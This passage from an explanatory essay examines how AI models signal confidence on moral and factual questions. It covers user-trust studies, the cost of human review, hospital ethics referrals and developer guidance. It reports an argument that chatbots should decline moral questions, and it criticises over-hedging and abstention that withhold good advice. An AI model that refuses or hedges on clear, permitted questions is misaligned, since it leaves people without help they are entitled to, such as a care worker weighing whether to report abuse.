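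In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants trusted an answer less when it opened with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

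Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has something better to rely on. Someone with a moral problem may have that, since they know the people involved and can ask what those people want.

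Moderate confidence can be more persuasive than certainty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100%, before and after an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also moved people toward the AI's position, but fewer people switched sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. The opinions included judgments about fairness, but nobody had to resolve a personal dilemma.

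Access to advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a 2026 paper on questions with correct answers, reports that people were far less likely to withhold an answer when they could consult an AI. With no money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 without access to the AI and 75.9 with it. Offering money for accuracy did not make them more willing to withhold answers. If moral advice has the same effect, a person who was rightly unsure might become confident without learning anything that settles the question.

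### When is human review worth the cost?

Suppose an organization lets a system decide some cases automatically and sends the rest to a person. A wrong automatic decision costs 10 units, and a review costs 2 and always corrects the mistake. If p is the chance that the system's decision is right, the expected cost of leaving it alone is:

10 × (1 − p)

Review is worthwhile when this exceeds 2, or when p is below 80%. The organization therefore reviews every case where the system reports less than 80% confidence. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases if the reported confidence is wrong.

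| Reported confidence | Actually right | What the rule does | Cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | Decides automatically | 3,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 95% | Sends to review | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 99% | 85% | Decides automatically | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

In the first row, the organization expects 50 mistakes and gets 350. In the second, it reviews 1,000 decisions to correct 50 of them. The total loss is the same, but overconfidence harms the people who receive wrong decisions, while underconfidence takes up reviewers' time and makes everyone wait. The system in the last row is also overconfident, but its overconfidence has no effect because both figures are above 80%.

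Good calibration alone doesn't make the rule useful. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the other half. If it reports 80% on all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the total cost is 2,000 whether the organization reviews every case or none. If it can tell the two halves apart, the organization can review only the harder half, which reduces the total to 1,250 (1,000 for review and 250 for errors in the easier half).

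Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they see the system's answer first and tend to agree with it. If they catch only a share s of its errors and introduce none of their own, review is worthwhile when:

10 × (1 − p) × s > 2

If s is one half, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. If s is one fifth, review is never worthwhile. An organization could make reviewers more independent by having them record their own judgment before they see the system's.

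### What counts as wrong in a hospital?

The calculation depends on the definition of "wrong", which in ethics can matter more than the system's accuracy. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors send ethical questions to a system that either answers each question at once or refers it to the hospital's ethics committee. One doctor asks whether to continue treating an unconscious patient who left no written instructions. The figures below are invented.

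| The answer is wrong if it | How often the system is right | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the hospital's written policy | 95% | Answer at once |
| Differs from what the committee would decide | 80% | Either |
| Differs from what the patient would have wanted | 65% | Refer to the committee |

The same answers look safe when judged against the hospital's policy but unsafe when judged against the patient's wishes. By the second standard, a referral is useful only if the committee can find out what the patient wanted, for example by speaking to the family.

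The hospital must also make a moral judgment about how bad each mistake is. An extra week of unwanted treatment is bad, but stopping treatment that the patient wanted may be irreversible. If the hospital rates the harm of wrongly stopping treatment at 100 units instead of 10, it should refer every decision to stop treatment when the system is less than 98% confident.

Suppose instead that an answer is right if a randomly chosen person agrees with it, and 65% of people do. If a reviewer chooses the majority answer, the other 35% will still disagree. Review can't remove that disagreement, but it can let the family state their views and make someone responsible for the decision.

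Recent medical evidence concerns factual questions, not ethical ones. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82 to 84% correctly, and its stated confidence was slightly lower. Warning the models that clinical details might be missing had little effect on their accuracy, as we would expect, because the questions still contained the same information.

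The researchers then removed the correct answer from each question and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. The test is slightly unfair because the questions themselves had lost no information, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate option. But a model that picks the best available answer when none is right could be dangerous in clinical ethics, where the missing information may be the patient's wishes.

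Researchers have rarely tested whether models notice such gaps in moral cases. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence and found only three that tested whether a model knows when it needs more information. Nearly all the papers gave models short cases that already highlighted the morally important facts. A doctor's question may leave out the most important fact, and a model's confidence on these test cases reveals little about how confident it would be without that fact.

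### When the person affected didn't ask for the advice

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the advice, question it or talk to a friend, but a patient whose place on a waiting list depends on an automated decision may not know that a system made it.

People seem to treat advice and delegation differently. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the US and the UK compare three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. The researchers used a questionnaire about each participant's values to decide what the chatbots would recommend:

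- One recommended the option that the participant's values favored and appealed to those values.
- Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value.
- The last appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

When choosing which chatbot to ask for advice, participants picked the last one most often, 40% of the time. For new tasks, they could also choose no chatbot, which they did 12% of the time when the chatbot would only advise them and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Their choices had no real consequences for them, and Park and colleagues inferred the favored options from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. All three chatbots sounded confident, so the experiment can't show whether expressing doubt would have made people more willing to delegate.

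People affected by an automated decision need a way to contest it. They need to know that a system was involved and the grounds for the decision, and someone with the power to change the decision has to hear their objection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires safeguards of this kind for some decisions made solely by automated means, including the right to human intervention.

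Overconfidence can undermine these protections, because nobody reviews the cases with the highest reported confidence. A hospital could counter this by checking a random sample of them. Out of 20 decisions made with 95% confidence, it should expect about one failure if the figure is accurate and about seven if the true success rate is 65%. The checkers must apply the standard the hospital chose in advance, or they may count a difference of moral opinion as a mistake.

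Using one system everywhere also makes its errors harder to escape. Some of the models in the kidney experiments, for example, always favored the younger patient. If every hospital used such a model, an older patient who was denied a kidney at one hospital would probably be denied one at the next for the same reason.

Advice to individuals can have a similar effect on a larger scale. If the 43-point gap for ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge carried over to a million users, 700,000 would approve of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it and 270,000 when it advised against it. A developer could therefore change the judgments of hundreds of thousands of people by changing the model's usual advice, and most of them might think they had made up their own minds. The real effect could be much smaller, since people may resist advice about their own lives more than advice about a hypothetical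 dilemma. Switching to another assistant may offer little protection, because different models tend to give similar advice.

### How much doubt should an assistant show?

An assistant could reproduce the public's disagreement by giving each answer as often as people do. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism. But a user who asked the same question twice could get opposite verdicts. Taubenfeld and colleagues regard the right response to real disagreement as an open question.

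Matching the majority instead would make an assistant's answers steadier, but not necessarily consistent. Snoswell and colleagues warn that combining many people's judgments can produce contradictions. Suppose three committee members agree that a doctor may help a patient die only if the patient is competent and the wish is stable:

| Member | Competent? | Stable wish? | May the doctor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
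| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An assistant that copied the majority on every question would do the same.

Reporting the spread of views avoids this problem because the assistant doesn't have to turn the votes into a verdict. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "Overton pluralism" for answers that present the range of reasonable views. Such information can affect people's doubt. It did in the Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues, where participants' written explanations mentioned the split more often than how certain either side had sounded. However, those percentages came from real votes, and a model might estimate such percentages badly. Developers would also have to decide which views are reasonable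 enough to include, and a user could still mistake the popular answer for the right one.

An assistant could also give its own verdict, explain its reasons, and say honestly how unsure it is. Snoswell and colleagues defend a related standard, that a moral advisor should be reasonable, as we expect of one another, rather than match a single correct answer. They argue that it should keep its verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them adequately, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. They add that users and communities should be able to steer it toward their own values within reasonable limits.

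Researchers seldom measure these qualities. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models with a reference answer, 28 measured consistency, 13 tested whether users could steer the model, and 10 assessed whether its verdicts were reasonable. None tested whether the reasons a model gives led to its verdict. Reasons help users predict an advisor's future verdicts only if the advisor relies on them. They may also fail to protect users from bad advice, since people in the footbridge experiment followed recommendations about as often with reasons as without.

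The most cautious approach is to leave the choice to the user. Krügel and colleagues argued in 2023 that chatbots should decline to answer when a question requires a moral stance, and ideally present arguments on both sides with a caveat. They also recognized that a chatbot can easily learn to identify a trolley dilemma but may miss the moral issue in an ordinary question about work or family. Presenting two sides also suggests that both deserve serious consideration, which is itself a moral judgment.

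Developers combine these approaches. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to approach moral questions as humbly as open factual ones, and to spread its confidence across different moral views. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political and social questions and generally not volunteer its own opinion. Anthropic also warns against false balance and deliberate vagueness, and wants Claude to consider that it talks to many people at once. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models to describe significant views fairly, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

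OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking doesn't settle how often a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected scores are:

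- confident answer: 4p
- hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- no answer: 2

When the probability p of being right is above 50%, a confident answer has the best expected score, and when p is below 50%, giving no answer does, so hedging is never the best choice. But if a confident wrong answer scores −4 points, a confident answer has an expected score of 8p − 4, and hedging is best when p is between 50% and about 83%. On a moral question, someone would still have to decide what counts as right before using either set of scores.

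### The case against too much hedging

Declining to answer prevents some mistakes but also withholds good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 paper on factual questions, describes a simulated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If a model's moral confidence is no better at identifying answers that miss the chosen standard, an equally cautious moral advisor would withhold a similar share of its good advice.

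Hedging can also make users trust good and bad answers less by the same amount. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, another 2026 paper, describes research in which hedging made people less confident in answers and less likely to accept them, without improving accuracy. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's abstaining on some questions made users with low perceived expertise, who may most need good advice, less likely to accept the advice it did give.

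Doubt is informative only if a model expresses it selectively. Suppose half of the moral questions people ask are hard. If a model hedges on 90% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones, a question it hedges on has a 53% chance of being hard, barely above the 50% chance for any question. If it hedges on 80% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, the chance is 89%. Adding "reasonable people disagree" to nearly every answer therefore deprives users of a warning that a question is hard.

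An assistant that expresses doubt when the moral answer is clear can do harm. If a care worker asks whether to report a colleague who hits residents, and the assistant replies that this is a complex question with many perspectives, she may put off reporting while the abuse continues. The assistant may not know whom she should contact or whether her job is at risk, but those are doubts about facts, and it is still clear that someone must protect the residents.

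Hedged advice can still steer the user's decision. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that moderate confidence can be more persuasive than certainty, so a developer could make a model more influential by adding a few cautious phrases. A list of considerations can also steer the user through its order and choice of examples, while making it harder to see what the assistant is recommending. Users can more easily challenge a recommendation that is stated openly.

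A model can limit these harms by stating exactly what is uncertain. For the dying mother's request, it could separate the medical and legal questions from the moral one, explain which answers would change its recommendation, and add that people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether to help. The son could then ask a doctor about pain relief and a lawyer about the law, and would know that neither could settle the moral question.
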